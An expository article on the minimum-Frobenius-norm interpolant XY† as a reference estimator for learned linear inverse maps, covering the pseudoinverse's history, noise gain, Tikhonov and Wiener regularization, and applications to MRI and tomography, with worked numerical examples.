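# The minimum-Frobenius-norm interpolant in linear inverse problems: a reference estimator and its robustness to measurement noise

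## Linear inverse problems and inverse maps learned from examples

A linear inverse problem is to recover a signal from measurements that depend on it linearly, usually with fewer measurements than unknowns. The signal may be an image, a sound recording or the density of tissue across a slice of the body. One way to solve such a problem is to collect examples with known measurements and signals, and look for a matrix that maps each set of measurements to its signal. Often infinitely many matrices do this exactly. The minimum-Frobenius-norm interpolant is the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. It has an explicit formula, and researchers use it as a reference for neural networks trained on the same examples.

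### Fewer measurements than unknowns

The standard model is y = Ax + noise, where x is the signal, a list of d numbers, and y is the list of m measurements, with m smaller than d. The m × d forward matrix A describes the measuring device. The noise in each measurement has variance σ².

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) fits this model. A scanner records an image's Fourier coefficients, each of which gives the strength of one wave pattern in the image, from broad bands to fine stripes. An examination can take more than 30 minutes, and skipping some coefficients shortens it (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018). Their paper, *fastMRI*, describes a public collection of scans for testing reconstruction methods. The knee images in this collection measure 320 by 320 pixels, so d = 102,400. On that grid, with a single receiver coil, a four-fold acceleration leaves about 25,600 coefficients and an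 eight-fold one about 12,800.

Three unknowns cannot be uniquely recovered from the two measurements x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃. The signals (1, 2, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (0, 1, 3) all give the measurements (3, 4), because adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to a signal leaves both measurements unchanged. The null space of A is the set of all changes to the signal that leave the measurements unchanged. In the lecture notes *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, Melnyk and Neumayer (2026) prove that, in general, the signals that best fit the measurements are one particular solution plus everything in the null space. For the accelerated scan, the null space contains every image built only from the skipped wave patterns, and at four-fold acceleration it has about 76,800 dimensions.

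In Jacques Hadamard's classical definition, a problem is well posed if a solution exists, is unique and changes continuously with the data. Even when the solution is unique, noise can make the result of direct inversion unusable. For example, a blurred photograph can have as many measurements as pixels and only one exact solution, but if the blur reduces a fine stripe pattern to a hundredth of its contrast, undoing the blur multiplies the noise in that pattern by a hundred.

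### Some matrix vocabulary

The small forward matrix above, with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), can illustrate most of the terms that follow.

The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into separate channels. Each channel takes the part of the input along one direction, multiplies it by a positive number called the singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The example has two channels. One stretches vectors along (1, 1, 2) by a factor of √3, and the other preserves the length of vectors along (1, −1, 0). The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, here 2.

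The operator norm is the largest singular value, 1.73 in the example, and is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The example has four entries equal to 1 and two equal to 0, so the squared entries sum to 4 and the Frobenius norm is 2. The squared singular values, 3 and 1, also sum to 4. The Frobenius norm therefore depends on every singular value, not only the largest as the operator norm does.

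Orthogonal projection onto a subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional analogue through the origin) replaces a vector with the nearest point in that subspace. For example, projecting (3.4, 3.7) onto the line through (3, 4) gives (3, 4), and the remainder (0.4, −0.3) is perpendicular to the line.

### Assuming that the signals lie in a subspace

Different signals can fit the same measurements, so choosing among them requires additional information. For a long time, this information was an assumption specified by hand. *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* (Tachella and Davies, 2026) describes the usual approach, which is to look for a signal that agrees with the measurements and also scores well on a chosen property, such as having few nonzero components or few abrupt jumps.

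The simplest structure of this sort, and the most important here, is a linear subspace. Every signal has the form x = Rz, where R is a d-by-s matrix with orthonormal columns and z is a vector of s numbers. The measurements are then y = ARz, a system of m equations in s unknowns. If A maps different signals in the subspace to different measurements, which requires s ≤ m, the noiseless problem has exactly one solution. In the small example, if every signal is a multiple of (1, 2, 2), then s = 1 and the measurements (6, 8) can come only from (2, 4, 4).

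In *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025) impose a slightly stronger condition, that A change the squared length of any signal in the subspace by at most a small fraction δ. Clearly different signals then remain clearly different after measurement. A suitably scaled random matrix meets this condition with high probability once m exceeds a constant times s·log d. One of their experiments uses d = 200, m = 100 and s = 5.

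There is a good case that this is realistic in quantitative MRI, where the signal is the rise and decay of the response at one point in the body over time. *Computational MRI with Physics-based Constraints* (2019) observes that the curves of different tissues follow similar trends, and uses a singular value decomposition to find a low-dimensional subspace for them. *Joint T1 and T2 Mapping with Tiny Dictionaries and Subspace-Constrained Reconstruction* (2018) uses four dimensions, a number chosen by rule of thumb. *OpenMRF* (2026), which presents open-source software for such scans, keeps enough dimensions to preserve 99.99% of the energy (the sum of squares) of the simulated curves.

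These examples differ from the theory in two respects. The MRI researchers compute their subspace from simulated physics, whereas Laus and colleagues treat it as unknown. The 99.99% figure also means that the data lie only near a subspace, whereas the theory assumes they lie exactly in one. Laus and colleagues concede that their main theorem is not useful for such data. Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia (2023) also assume an exact subspace in *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift*. They list this assumption as a limitation and add that real data may follow a curved low-dimensional set instead.

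### Learning the inverse map from solved examples

The other option is to learn the structure from examples. A training pair consists of a signal and its measurements, for instance (1, 2, 2) with (3, 4). Given n such pairs, the signals form the columns of a d-by-n matrix X, and the measurements form the columns of an m-by-n matrix Y. An inverse map W is a d-by-m matrix that turns measurements into an estimate of the signal. *An Efficient Approach for Computing Optimal Low-Rank Regularized Inverse Matrices* (2014), an early example of this approach, fits such a matrix, with a cap on its rank, to the training pairs without using A. Each later reconstruction then takes one matrix-vector multiplication.

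In imaging, neural networks now do this job. Tachella and Davies cite a gain of 6 decibels over a standard hand-made method in accelerated MRI, which means the squared error falls to about a quarter. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (Giannakopoulos, Gautham Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinical studies found learned reconstructions at four-fold acceleration diagnostically interchangeable with full scans, and that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared such networks. Clinics typically accelerate scans four-fold with these networks and two-fold without them. The networks are nonlinear and far more elaborate than a single matrix, so results proved about W don't automatically apply to them. The advantage of the matrix is that one can work out exactly what it does.

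Solved examples are also hard to obtain. Tachella and Davies argue that they exist mainly for problems that someone has, in effect, already solved, often by measuring for longer or with more radiation.

An interpolant is an inverse map that reproduces every training pair exactly, so that WY = X. For the single pair above, one interpolant multiplies (1, 2, 2) by y₁/3 and has Frobenius norm 1. Another multiplies it by y₂/4 and has norm 0.75. A third multiplies it by 0.12y₁ + 0.16y₂ and has norm 0.6, the smallest possible. This third map is the minimum-norm interpolant, written XY† in notation that the next section explains.

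All interpolants of this pair agree on every multiple of (3, 4), and so on every noiseless measurement that the subspace model allows, but they disagree everywhere else. More examples of the same kind do not resolve this disagreement, because when the signals fill an s-dimensional subspace and the measurements are noiseless, the columns of Y span only s of the m measurement directions, however large n becomes. In the experiment with m = 100 and s = 5, the training data do not determine the inverse map in the other 95 directions.

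An interpolant may also fail to exist. One always exists if the columns of Y are linearly independent, which requires n to be at most m. One also exists for any n if the data are noiseless and A maps different signals in the subspace to different measurements. The fastMRI knee collection has 34,742 training images. With one fixed sampling pattern and 25,600 coefficients, the columns of WY span at most 25,600 dimensions, so a matrix W can reproduce all the images only if they also span at most 25,600 dimensions.

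### Three places where noise can enter

Test noise is noise in the measurements of a new signal, taken after the inverse map is fixed. In *Operator learning meets inverse problems*, Nelsen and Yang (2025) point out that this noise is awkward for a learned map because noisy measurements generally lie outside the range of the forward process, where the true inverse is undefined. The learned map's output at such a point depends on how the map was fitted.

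Suppose that the true signal is (1, 2, 2) and that noise changes its measurements from (3, 4) to (3.4, 3.7). The interpolant that uses only the first measurement has an error of length 0.4, and the one that uses only the second has an error of 0.225. The minimum-norm interpolant returns (1, 2, 2) exactly. Other interpolants can have arbitrarily large errors. For example, 4y₁ − 3y₂ is zero at (3, 4), so adding 10(4y₁ − 3y₂) to the first entry of the minimum-norm interpolant's output preserves the fit to the training pair but causes an error of 25 at (3.4, 3.7). If the noise is instead in the direction of (3, 4) and changes the measurements to (3.3, 4.4), every interpolant returns a signal that is 10% too large, an error of 0.3, because these are also the noiseless measurements of that larger signal.

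Training measurement noise affects the columns of Y, the inputs from which the map is learned. Suppose the same disturbance affects the example instead of the new signal, so the training pair matches (3.3, 4.4) with (1, 2, 2). Any interpolant of that pair then maps the clean measurements (3, 4) to a signal about 9% too small. This error is part of the map, so it does not average out over many new signals as test noise can, since test noise differs for each signal.

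Signal noise, or label noise, is error in the columns of X, the outputs that the map is trained to produce. If the training signal for the measurements (3, 4) is recorded as (1.5, 2, 2), with an error of 0.5, an interpolant returns that same signal for those measurements, including the full error.

Results about one of these cases do not transfer to the others, and it is easy to quote a result for the wrong case, partly because of notation. In ordinary regression, x is the input and y the output, so "noise in y" means label noise. In an inverse problem, y is the input of the learned map, so "noise in y" means measurement noise. Nelsen and Yang stress this reversal and note that it leads to an errors-in-variables problem, which is harder than fitting noisy outputs. Kausik and colleagues say that where the noise occurs is the main difference between their work and most earlier theory of overfitting,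 which assumes clean inputs and noisy outputs. Laus and colleagues use exact training data and add noise only to the test measurements.

Real data can mix the pure cases. The reference images in fastMRI come from full scans, which are noisy, and Zbontar and colleagues produce the accelerated measurements by deleting coefficients from those scans. The same random errors therefore appear in both X and Y.

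### Which interpolant to compare a network with

Gradient descent starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers in a network) and repeatedly changes them by small steps in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. Weight decay adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to that error, so each step also shrinks the weights slightly. A deep linear network is a product of several matrices, W_L···W₁, trained together with no nonlinearity between them. The product is a single inverse map, but gradient descent follows a different path to it than if it adjusted one matrix directly.

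If such a network fits its training pairs, it is one of infinitely many interpolants, or close to one. A low training error does not reveal which, and the choice matters as soon as the measurements contain noise. Trained reconstruction networks can react badly to small changes in their measurements. Judging a network therefore requires a particular inverse map to compare it with. Laus and colleagues use XY†, which they call the "oracle" solution, but so far only an example with one noise-free training pair supports that name. We still need to establish whether XY† is the right interpolant to compare a trained network with, and how it behaves when the noise is in the test measurements, the training measurements or the training signals.

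## 1955 to 1973: the pseudoinverse and the smallest matrix that fits the training pairs

If the matrix of training measurements Y has an inverse, the equation WY = X has the single solution W = XY⁻¹. But only a square matrix with linearly independent columns has an inverse, and the training measurements rarely form such a matrix. Every matrix has a pseudoinverse, and replacing Y⁻¹ with the pseudoinverse Y† gives the solution W = XY†.

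### Two discoveries of the same matrix

E. H. Moore was the first to find the substitute, between 1910 and 1920, and called it the "general reciprocal". *The Moore of the Moore–Penrose Inverse* (Ben-Israel, 2002) restates his results in modern notation. For any matrix B, the reciprocal B† is the only matrix that has its columns in the span of B's rows and makes BB† the orthogonal projection onto the span of B's columns. Moore's own notation was so idiosyncratic that hardly anyone could read it, and his work was being forgotten even before he died in 1932.

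Roger Penrose, then a student at Cambridge and later famous for work on black holes, rediscovered the matrix in 1955. Penrose's definition consists of four equations:

BB†B = B,  B†BB† = B†,  (BB†)ᵀ = BB†,  (B†B)ᵀ = B†B.

For every B, exactly one matrix B† satisfies all four conditions, and it is the same as Moore's. This time the idea spread, and in *Generalized inverses of matrices* (1986) Ben-Israel counted about 2,000 articles and 15 books on the subject since Penrose's paper.

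*What Is a Generalized Inverse of a Matrix?* (2020) explains that mathematicians also use weaker inverses, which satisfy only some of the four equations. In the earlier example with one training pair, Y is the single column (3, 4), and a row (g₁, g₂) satisfies the equation BB†B = B whenever 3g₁ + 4g₂ = 1. The rows (1/3, 0), (0, 1/4) and (0.12, 0.16) all satisfy it, and multiplying the signal (1, 2, 2) by each of them gives the three interpolants compared earlier. If BB† must also be symmetric, then 4g₁ = 3g₂, which leaves only (0.12, 0.16). This row is Y†, and XY† is the interpolant with norm 0.6.

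In terms of the singular value decomposition, the pseudoinverse maps each channel's output direction back to its input direction and divides by the singular value. It maps any vector perpendicular to all the output directions to zero. Dividing by a small singular value amplifies noise, as in the earlier example of the blurred photograph.

Moore considered only equations that have a solution. Bjerhammar, in a 1951 paper on geodetic calculations, and Penrose, in a second paper in 1956, applied the same matrix to equations without one. Penrose defined the best approximate solution of a matrix equation as the matrix that gives the smallest sum of squared errors or, if several tie, the one among them with the smallest sum of squared entries. For the equation WY = X, this is XY†, whether or not an exact fit exists.

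### Kohonen's associative memory

Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973), in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, applied Penrose's results to associative memory, in which a cue retrieves the item stored with it. One matrix stores all the items, and recall means multiplying it by a cue. The cues are the columns of Y and the items are the columns of X, so the matrix is an inverse map.

A year earlier, Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, had built the memory by multiplying each item by its transposed cue and summing the results, which gives XYᵀ up to a constant factor. Multiplying this matrix by a cue returns a sum of all the stored items, each weighted by the inner product between its own cue and the cue presented. The unwanted items in this sum, called crosstalk, disappear only when the cues are perpendicular. For example, if two cues have length 1 and an inner product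 of 0.6, recalling the first item returns that item plus 0.6 times the second.

The 1973 version is XYᵀ(YYᵀ)†, which equals XY†. The extra factor corrects for the overlap between cues, so recall is perfect whenever the cues are linearly independent. Kohonen and Ruohonen call this a rather mild condition if there are no more pairs than entries in a cue. With more pairs, there is generally no exact solution, and XY† gives the least-squares approximation. Kohonen and Ruohonen point out that linear regression of the items on the cues gives the same formula. They wanted to implement the memory in linear analogue hardware such as an electrical network.

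They also quote Penrose's formula for all the exact solutions, which contains an arbitrary matrix, and set that matrix to zero in their theorem. The choice makes no difference for perfect cues, since every exact solution recalls the stored items equally well. The reason for choosing zero comes from noise. Showing this requires separating XY† from what the other interpolants add to it, then working out what the addition does to a noisy measurement.

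### What the other interpolants add

The matrix YY† is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the training measurements, so YY†Y = Y. Take any interpolant W and split it into two parts:

W = WYY† + W(I − YY†).

Since WY = X, the first part is XY†, whichever interpolant we started from. Every interpolant therefore has the form

W = XY† + V(I − YY†)

for some d-by-m matrix V. Conversely, if an interpolant exists at all, every choice of V gives one, because (I − YY†)Y = 0. The term V(I − YY†) is the off-subspace component. It acts only on measurement directions perpendicular to all the training measurements, so it has no effect on the training error.

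Each row of XY† lies in the span of the training measurements, and each row of the off-subspace component is perpendicular to that span. By Pythagoras' theorem, applied row by row, the squared Frobenius norms add:

‖W‖² = ‖XY†‖² + ‖V(I − YY†)‖².

The first term is the same for all interpolants. The second is zero only if the off-subspace component is zero, so XY† is the unique interpolant with the smallest Frobenius norm. In the example with the pair (3, 4) and (1, 2, 2), the interpolant that uses only the first measurement has a squared norm of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the one that uses only the second has a squared norm of 0.36 + 0.2025 = 0.5625. In both sums, 0.36 is the squared norm of XY†.

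The argument treats the rows separately, so each row of XY†, which estimates one entry of the signal, is also the smallest that fits the training pairs.

This all assumes that an exact fit exists, which is true exactly when XY†Y = X. In other words, whenever a linear combination of the training measurements is zero, the same combination of the training signals must also be zero. For noiseless measurements, where Y = AX, this means that A is one-to-one on the span of the training signals. The condition fails, for example, if A keeps only the first two of three coordinates and the training signals are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Both signals have the measurements (1, 1), so no map can return both, and XY† returns their average, (1, 1, 0.5).

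The same split works when no exact fit exists. It follows from Kohonen and Ruohonen's proof that the squared training error of any W equals that of XY† plus ‖(W − XY†)Y‖². Matrices with the same error as XY† therefore differ from it only by an off-subspace component, and XY† again has the smallest Frobenius norm among them.

### Why the norm measures noise

Suppose the training measurements are noiseless and a new signal x lies in the span of the training signals. Then x = Xc for some weights c, and its noiseless measurements are AXc = Yc. Any interpolant returns WYc = Xc = x. If the new measurements contain noise e, the output is x + We, so the error is We, which does not depend on the signal.

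The error in entry i of the signal is the sum of Wᵢⱼeⱼ over all the measurements j. If the noise has mean zero and variance σ² in each measurement, and is uncorrelated between measurements, the cross terms average to zero and the expected square is σ² times the sum of the Wᵢⱼ². Adding up the entries gives

E‖We‖² = σ²‖W‖²,

where the norm on the right is the Frobenius norm. The noise gain is this squared norm. The identity does not require Gaussian noise. Dokmanić and Gribonval (2018), in *Concentration of the Frobenius norm of generalized matrix inverses*, give it as the reason for preferring inverses with a small Frobenius norm.

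Setting the off-subspace component to zero removes its squared norm from the noise gain without affecting recovery, because the component maps noiseless measurements of signals in the training span to zero. When the noise is uncorrelated and has equal variance in every measurement, XY† has the smallest expected error of all linear maps that are exact on the training span. Dokmanić and Gribonval (2017), in *Beyond Moore-Penrose Part I*, restate the corresponding classical result that, under such noise, the pseudoinverse of a forward matrix with more measurements than unknowns is the best linear unbiased estimator. Maps that are not exact on the span, such as the Wiener filter, can have a smaller expected error.

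If the new signal x lies outside the training span, the error also contains the term (WA − I)x, and a small Frobenius norm does not make that term small.

Matrices that recover the unknowns exactly from noiseless measurements can have very different Frobenius norms. In one experiment, Dokmanić and Gribonval used random Gaussian matrices that relate 20 unknowns to 30 measurements. They obtained exact inverses by solving for the unknowns from 20 randomly chosen measurements and ignoring the other ten. Some of these inverses had Frobenius norms of up to 2,000. For the pseudoinverse, the average squared norm at this size is 20/9, which corresponds to a norm of about 1.5.

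An engineer may still have a reason to accept a larger norm. Dokmanić and Gribonval began with a touchscreen that locates fingers from disturbances in light passing through a glass panel. It had to refresh quickly on limited hardware, and multiplying by a full matrix took too long, so they studied the inverse with the smallest sum of absolute entries, which contains many zeros. For large Gaussian matrices with twice as many measurements as unknowns, half of its entries are zero, and their limiting formula gives a noise gain of about 1.5 times the minimum. On a touchscreen, halving the number of multiplications may justify the extra noise. *Beyond Moore-Penrose Part II* (2017) describes the sparse inverse's norm as relatively close to the minimum over a large range of matrix shapes.

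### An example with three coordinates

Let A keep the first two of three coordinates, and let every signal be a multiple of (1, 1, 1). One training pair, the signal (1, 1, 1) with its measurements (1, 1), is enough to find a map that recovers every such signal. The pseudoinverse of the column (1, 1) is the row (1/2, 1/2), so every entry of XY† is 1/2. The map averages the two measurements and puts the average in all three coordinates.

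Another interpolant copies the two measurements to their own coordinates and fills the missing third coordinate with their average. The pseudoinverse of the forward matrix, A†, also copies the two measurements but puts zero in the third coordinate. The table compares the three maps on the signal (2, 2, 2) when noise changes its measurements from (2, 2) to (2.3, 1.9).

| Inverse map | Rows | Noise gain | Largest singular value | Output for (2.3, 1.9) | Squared error |
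|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XY† | (1/2, 1/2), (1/2, 1/2), (1/2, 1/2) | 1.5 | 1.22 | (2.1, 2.1, 2.1) | 0.03 |
| Other interpolant | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) | 2.5 | 1.22 | (2.3, 1.9, 2.1) | 0.11 |
| A† | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | (2.3, 1.9, 0) | 4.10 |

The off-subspace component of the other interpolant has rows (1/2, −1/2), (−1/2, 1/2) and (0, 0). Its output depends only on the difference between the two measurements, which is pure noise for these signals, and the component adds exactly 1 to the noise gain.

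### Correlated noise

The difference between the two measurements can be useful even when it is pure noise, if the noise is correlated. Suppose the noise in the first measurement has variance 1, and the noise in the second is the same disturbance plus an independent one of variance 3. The second measurement then adds no information about the signal, and the best exact map copies the first measurement into all three coordinates. Its expected squared error is 3, against 5.25 for XY†. Each of its rows is (1, 0) = (1/2, 1/2) + (1/2, −1/2). The second term is an off-subspace component, which the best map now needs because it uses the difference between the measurements to cancel part of the noise in their average.

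In general, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, and suppose that it is invertible. The expected squared error of an exact map is then the squared Frobenius norm of WΣ^(1/2), where Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric square root of Σ. Multiplying the measurements by Σ^(−1/2) makes the noise uncorrelated with equal variances, so the earlier result applies to the transformed data. Converting back to the original measurements gives

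W = X(Σ^(−1/2)Y)†Σ^(−1/2).

If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, this is XY†. For other covariances the two can differ, as the example shows, so treating XY† as the best exact map makes an assumption about the noise as well as the signals.

### Other ways to measure size

The Frobenius norm suits random noise, but someone concerned about the worst disturbance of a given length would use the operator norm. Both are Schatten norms. The Schatten p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of the singular values' p-th powers. It equals the Frobenius norm when p = 2, the sum of the singular values (the nuclear norm) when p = 1, and the operator norm in the limit of large p.

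Among all interpolants, XY† minimizes every unitarily invariant norm. For any interpolant W, XY† = WYY†, so XY† is W multiplied by an orthogonal projection, which cannot increase any singular value. Dokmanić and Gribonval use a short argument that works directly with the norms. An orthogonal projection P is the average of the identity and the reflection 2P − I. Multiplying W by a reflection leaves its singular values unchanged, so WP is the average of two matrices with the same norm as W, and by the triangle inequality its norm cannot be larger. They apply the argument to generalized inverses of a single matrix, for which Ziętak had proved the corresponding theorem in 1997. It also applies to interpolants because it requires only that P be an orthogonal projection.

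The minimizer is unique for every finite p, but not always for the operator norm. Dokmanić and Gribonval give a 2-by-3 matrix with infinitely many generalized inverses that have the same operator norm as the pseudoinverse. In the three-coordinate example, both interpolants in the table have the largest singular value √1.5, or about 1.22, because the worst disturbance for both lies along (1, 1), where they agree. The second interpolant also has a singular value of 1 along (1, −1), where XY† has 0, so its average error is larger, although its worst-case error is the same.

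Under norms that depend on the individual entries, a different interpolant can have a smaller norm than XY†. For the single pair (3, 4) and (1, 2, 2), the absolute values of the entries of XY† add up to 1.4, and those of the interpolant that uses only the second measurement add up to 1.25. The same effect produces the sparse inverse for the touchscreen.

### XY† is not A†

XY† and A† are easy to confuse because both contain a pseudoinverse and both produce a signal from measurements. Computing A† requires the forward matrix but no examples, and applying it gives the shortest signal that fits the measurements. For the forward matrix with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), A† turns the measurements (3, 4) into roughly (0.67, 1.67, 2.33). This signal fits the measurements exactly, but it differs from the true signal (1, 2, 2), which is slightly longer.

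To see what XY† computes, write the training signals as X = RZ, with R the orthonormal basis of the signal subspace as before and Z the coefficients of all the training signals. Suppose that the training signals fill the subspace, so that Z has full row rank, and that A is one-to-one on it. Then Y = ARZ, and the pseudoinverse of this product is Z†(AR)†. Since ZZ† is the identity,

XY† = RZZ†(AR)† = R(AR)†.

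The coefficients cancel, so with noiseless training data XY† depends only on the forward matrix A and the subspace. Once the examples span the subspace, adding more or changing their distribution within it has no effect on the map. Someone who knew A and the subspace could compute the same map without any examples, by finding the signal in the subspace whose measurements are closest to the observed ones, which partly justifies the name "oracle". Laus and colleagues describe a robust solution as one that is accurate on measurements of the signal subspace and gives zero output for measurements perpendicular to them. If the accuracy is perfect, XY† is the only matrix with both properties, though this does not show that gradient descent finds it.

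The formula also gives the noise gain, which is the sum of the reciprocals of the squared singular values of AR. Laus and colleagues assume that A changes the squared length of any signal in the subspace by at most a fraction δ. The squared singular values then lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, so the noise gain lies between s/(1 + δ) and s/(1 − δ), where s is the dimension of the subspace. For small δ, the noise gain is therefore close to s, regardless of the number of measurements.

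The two maps do coincide in one case. For noiseless training data,

XY† = XXᵀAᵀ(AXXᵀAᵀ)†.

If XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity, the multiple cancels and the right-hand side becomes Aᵀ(AAᵀ)†, which is A†. The training signals are then equally strong in every direction of the d-dimensional space and uncorrelated between directions, like images of pure static, so A† is the map learned from examples with no structure to exploit. With fewer measurements than signal entries, no interpolant of such data exists, and XY† is only the smallest least-squares fit.

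For structured signals, A† can amplify noise much more than XY† does. Take the dimensions from the experiment of Laus and colleagues, d = 200, m = 100 and s = 5, and let A be a Gaussian matrix scaled to preserve squared length on average. Dokmanić and Gribonval's formula for the norm of a Gaussian matrix's pseudoinverse gives A† a noise gain of about 100. Applied to AR, which is also Gaussian, the formula gives XY† a noise gain of about 5.3. A† also loses part of the signal, because A†A is an orthogonal projection onto 100 of the 200 dimensions. Dokmanić and Gribonval note that for Gaussian matrices this projection is on average m/d times the identity. Even without noise, then, A† loses on average half of the signal's squared length, whereas XY† recovers the signal exactly.

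## 1960s to 2020: penalties, projection and the price of an exact fit

Among maps that are exact on the training signals, XY† amplifies uncorrelated noise the least. An inexact map can amplify it even less, and researchers working on inverse problems had reasons to accept inexact maps long before anyone trained a reconstruction network.

### Why exact solutions lost favour

Suppose a gauge records the total rainfall since the start of an hour, and a meteorologist wants the rate of rainfall in each of d equal intervals. Each total is 1/d times the sum of the rates so far, so the exact solution subtracts each total from the next and multiplies by d. Noise of variance σ² in each total then gives every rate after the first an expected squared error of 2σ²d². For σ = 0.01, this error is 0.02 with ten intervals and 2 with a hundred. The error grows without limit as the intervals shrink, so the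 problem is not well posed in Hadamard's sense.

The classical warning against exact fits concerns estimates that reproduce the new measurements exactly, including their noise. An interpolant fits the training pairs exactly but need not reproduce a noisy new measurement. The warning still applies to interpolants, because if A weakens some training signal a hundredfold, every interpolant has to amplify that signal's measurements a hundredfold, along with any noise in the same direction.

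### Tikhonov's penalty and the Wiener filter

In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov proposed a compromise, which is to choose the signal that minimizes

‖Ax − y‖² + α‖x‖².

In a channel of A with singular value τ, exact inversion multiplies the measurement by 1/τ, and Tikhonov's method multiplies it by τ/(τ² + α). Switching from exact inversion to Tikhonov's method with α = 0.01 lowers the multiplier from 1 to 0.99 when τ = 1, and from 100 to 0.99 when τ = 0.01.

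Behrens, Iske and colleagues (2026), in *A remark on an error analysis for classical and learned Tikhonov regularization schemes*, give a bound that shows the trade-off. Let the largest singular value of A be 1, let the noise have length at most ε, and let the true signal be Aᵀz for some z of length at most ρ, which is a smoothness requirement. For α up to 1, the error is then at most

½(ε/√α + ρ√α).

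The first term comes from noise and the second from shrinking the signal. If ε is at most ρ, the best choice is α = ε/ρ, which gives a bound of √(ερ). As α approaches zero, the noise term grows without limit.

The Wiener filter, which Norbert Wiener developed in the 1940s, is the linear map with the smallest mean squared error for given signal and noise covariances. With noiseless training pairs, XXᵀ/n can stand in for the signal covariance, and the filter becomes

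W = XYᵀ(YYᵀ + nσ²I)⁻¹.

The same matrix minimizes ‖WY − X‖² + nσ²‖W‖², so it balances the fit to the training pairs against the noise gain. If the training signals are uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction, with XXᵀ = nI, the matrix is the one Tikhonov's method gives with α = σ².

As the noise level σ goes to zero, the Wiener filter tends to XY†, whether or not an exact fit exists. For each nonzero singular value t of Y, the filter contains the factor t/(t² + nσ²) where the pseudoinverse has 1/t, and the first tends to the second. The filter maps measurement directions absent from the training data to zero at every noise level, so it has no off-subspace component either.

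In the earlier example with three coordinates, A keeps the first two and every signal is a multiple c of (1, 1, 1). Let the average of c² be 1. XY† averages the two measurements, and its expected squared error is 1.5σ². The Wiener filter adds the measurements and divides by 2 + σ² instead of 2, so its error is 3σ²/(2 + σ²). At σ² = 1, the Wiener filter shrinks every signal to two thirds of its size and has an error of 1.0, compared with 1.5 for XY†. At σ² = 0.01, its error is 0.0149, compared with 0.0150 for XY†.

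The gap has a simple form when the signal's coefficients in the channels of A are uncorrelated. If the coefficient in a channel has mean square Π, the error of the exact map in that channel is

1 + σ²/(Πτ²)

times the error of the Wiener filter. The fraction is the ratio of noise to signal in the channel's measurement, so exactness costs little where the signal dominates and a great deal where the noise does. In the setting of Laus and colleagues, τ is close to 1 on the signal subspace, so the price of exactness is small unless the noise is comparable to the signal itself.

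### Adding noise during training

One can also obtain the penalty without writing it down. Suppose that each time a training measurement y is used, fresh noise e of variance σ² is added to it. For a linear map, the cross terms average to zero and

E‖W(y + e) − x‖² = ‖Wy − x‖² + σ²‖W‖².

The second term, summed over n pairs, is exactly the penalty nσ²‖W‖². Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved a version of this for neural networks, where small added noise acts like a penalty on the squared derivatives of the network's output with respect to its inputs. For a linear map these derivatives are the entries of W, so the penalty is again the squared Frobenius norm. The argument needs new noise at every step, so it does not apply to fitting one fixed set of noisy measurements exactly.

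Weight decay on a single matrix has the same effect. If the training error is the sum of squared errors over the n pairs, weight decay of strength λ gives the Wiener filter for noise of variance λ/n, whether or not λ was chosen with that noise level in mind.

### When the assumed noise level is wrong

Both the penalty and the added noise require a noise level, which XY† does not. Behrens and colleagues found that if the actual noise is r times the assumed noise, their worst-case error is ½(√r + 1/√r) times the best achievable one. A fourfold mistake in either direction raises the error by 25%, and a hundredfold mistake multiplies it by about five. Assuming no noise makes r infinite, so the formula gives no bound.

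They compared Tikhonov's method with two neural networks whose layers imitate the steps of an iterative algorithm. One test was to recover small images of handwritten digits from simulated X-ray measurements at 30 angles. The other was a running-total problem like the rain gauge, with 50 unknowns. A wrong noise level affected the networks much as it affected Tikhonov's method. At a given noise level, each network did best when it had been trained at that level.

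The networks' errors were generally smaller, and the advantage grew when Behrens and colleagues confined the signals in the running-total problem to an eight-dimensional subspace. They explain that the networks could learn the subspace, whereas Tikhonov's method uses no training data. But XY† and the learned Wiener filter also exploit the subspace, and the comparison included neither. The results therefore show that learning from examples helps, but not whether a network learned more from them than a single matrix would have.

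### Learned filters for tomography and learned spectral regularization

Recent work applies the penalized fit to problems where a full matrix W would be too large or too hard to interpret. In X-ray tomography, the standard fast method is filtered back-projection, which filters the measurements from each angle and then spreads them back across the image along the rays. In *Data-Driven Filter Design for Flexible and Noise-Robust Tomographic Imaging*, Fathi, Skorikov and van Leeuwen (2026) learn the filter from training pairs. In the general form of their method, the inverse map is AᵀB, and B minimizes the mean squared error plus λ‖B‖².

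If the signals are uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction, the learned map multiplies a channel with singular value τ by

τ³/(τ⁴ + σ²τ² + λ).

Setting λ to zero gives the Wiener filter, τ/(τ² + σ²), because the noise in the training measurements acts as a penalty. Setting σ to zero as well gives the pseudoinverse A†, with filter 1/τ.

Because its last step is fixed as Aᵀ, this map's output never contains anything from the null space of A. In the three-coordinate example, its third coordinate would always be zero. XY† fills that coordinate correctly because it is fitted to training signals in which the third coordinate depends on the other two. In exchange for the fixed last step, Fathi and colleagues get a fast method with few parameters. In their experiments, the learned filters consistently improved on conventional back-projection in two and three dimensions. Filters trained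 on synthetic scans of flat objects also worked on real measurements, producing images of comparable quality to advanced iterative methods with much less computation.

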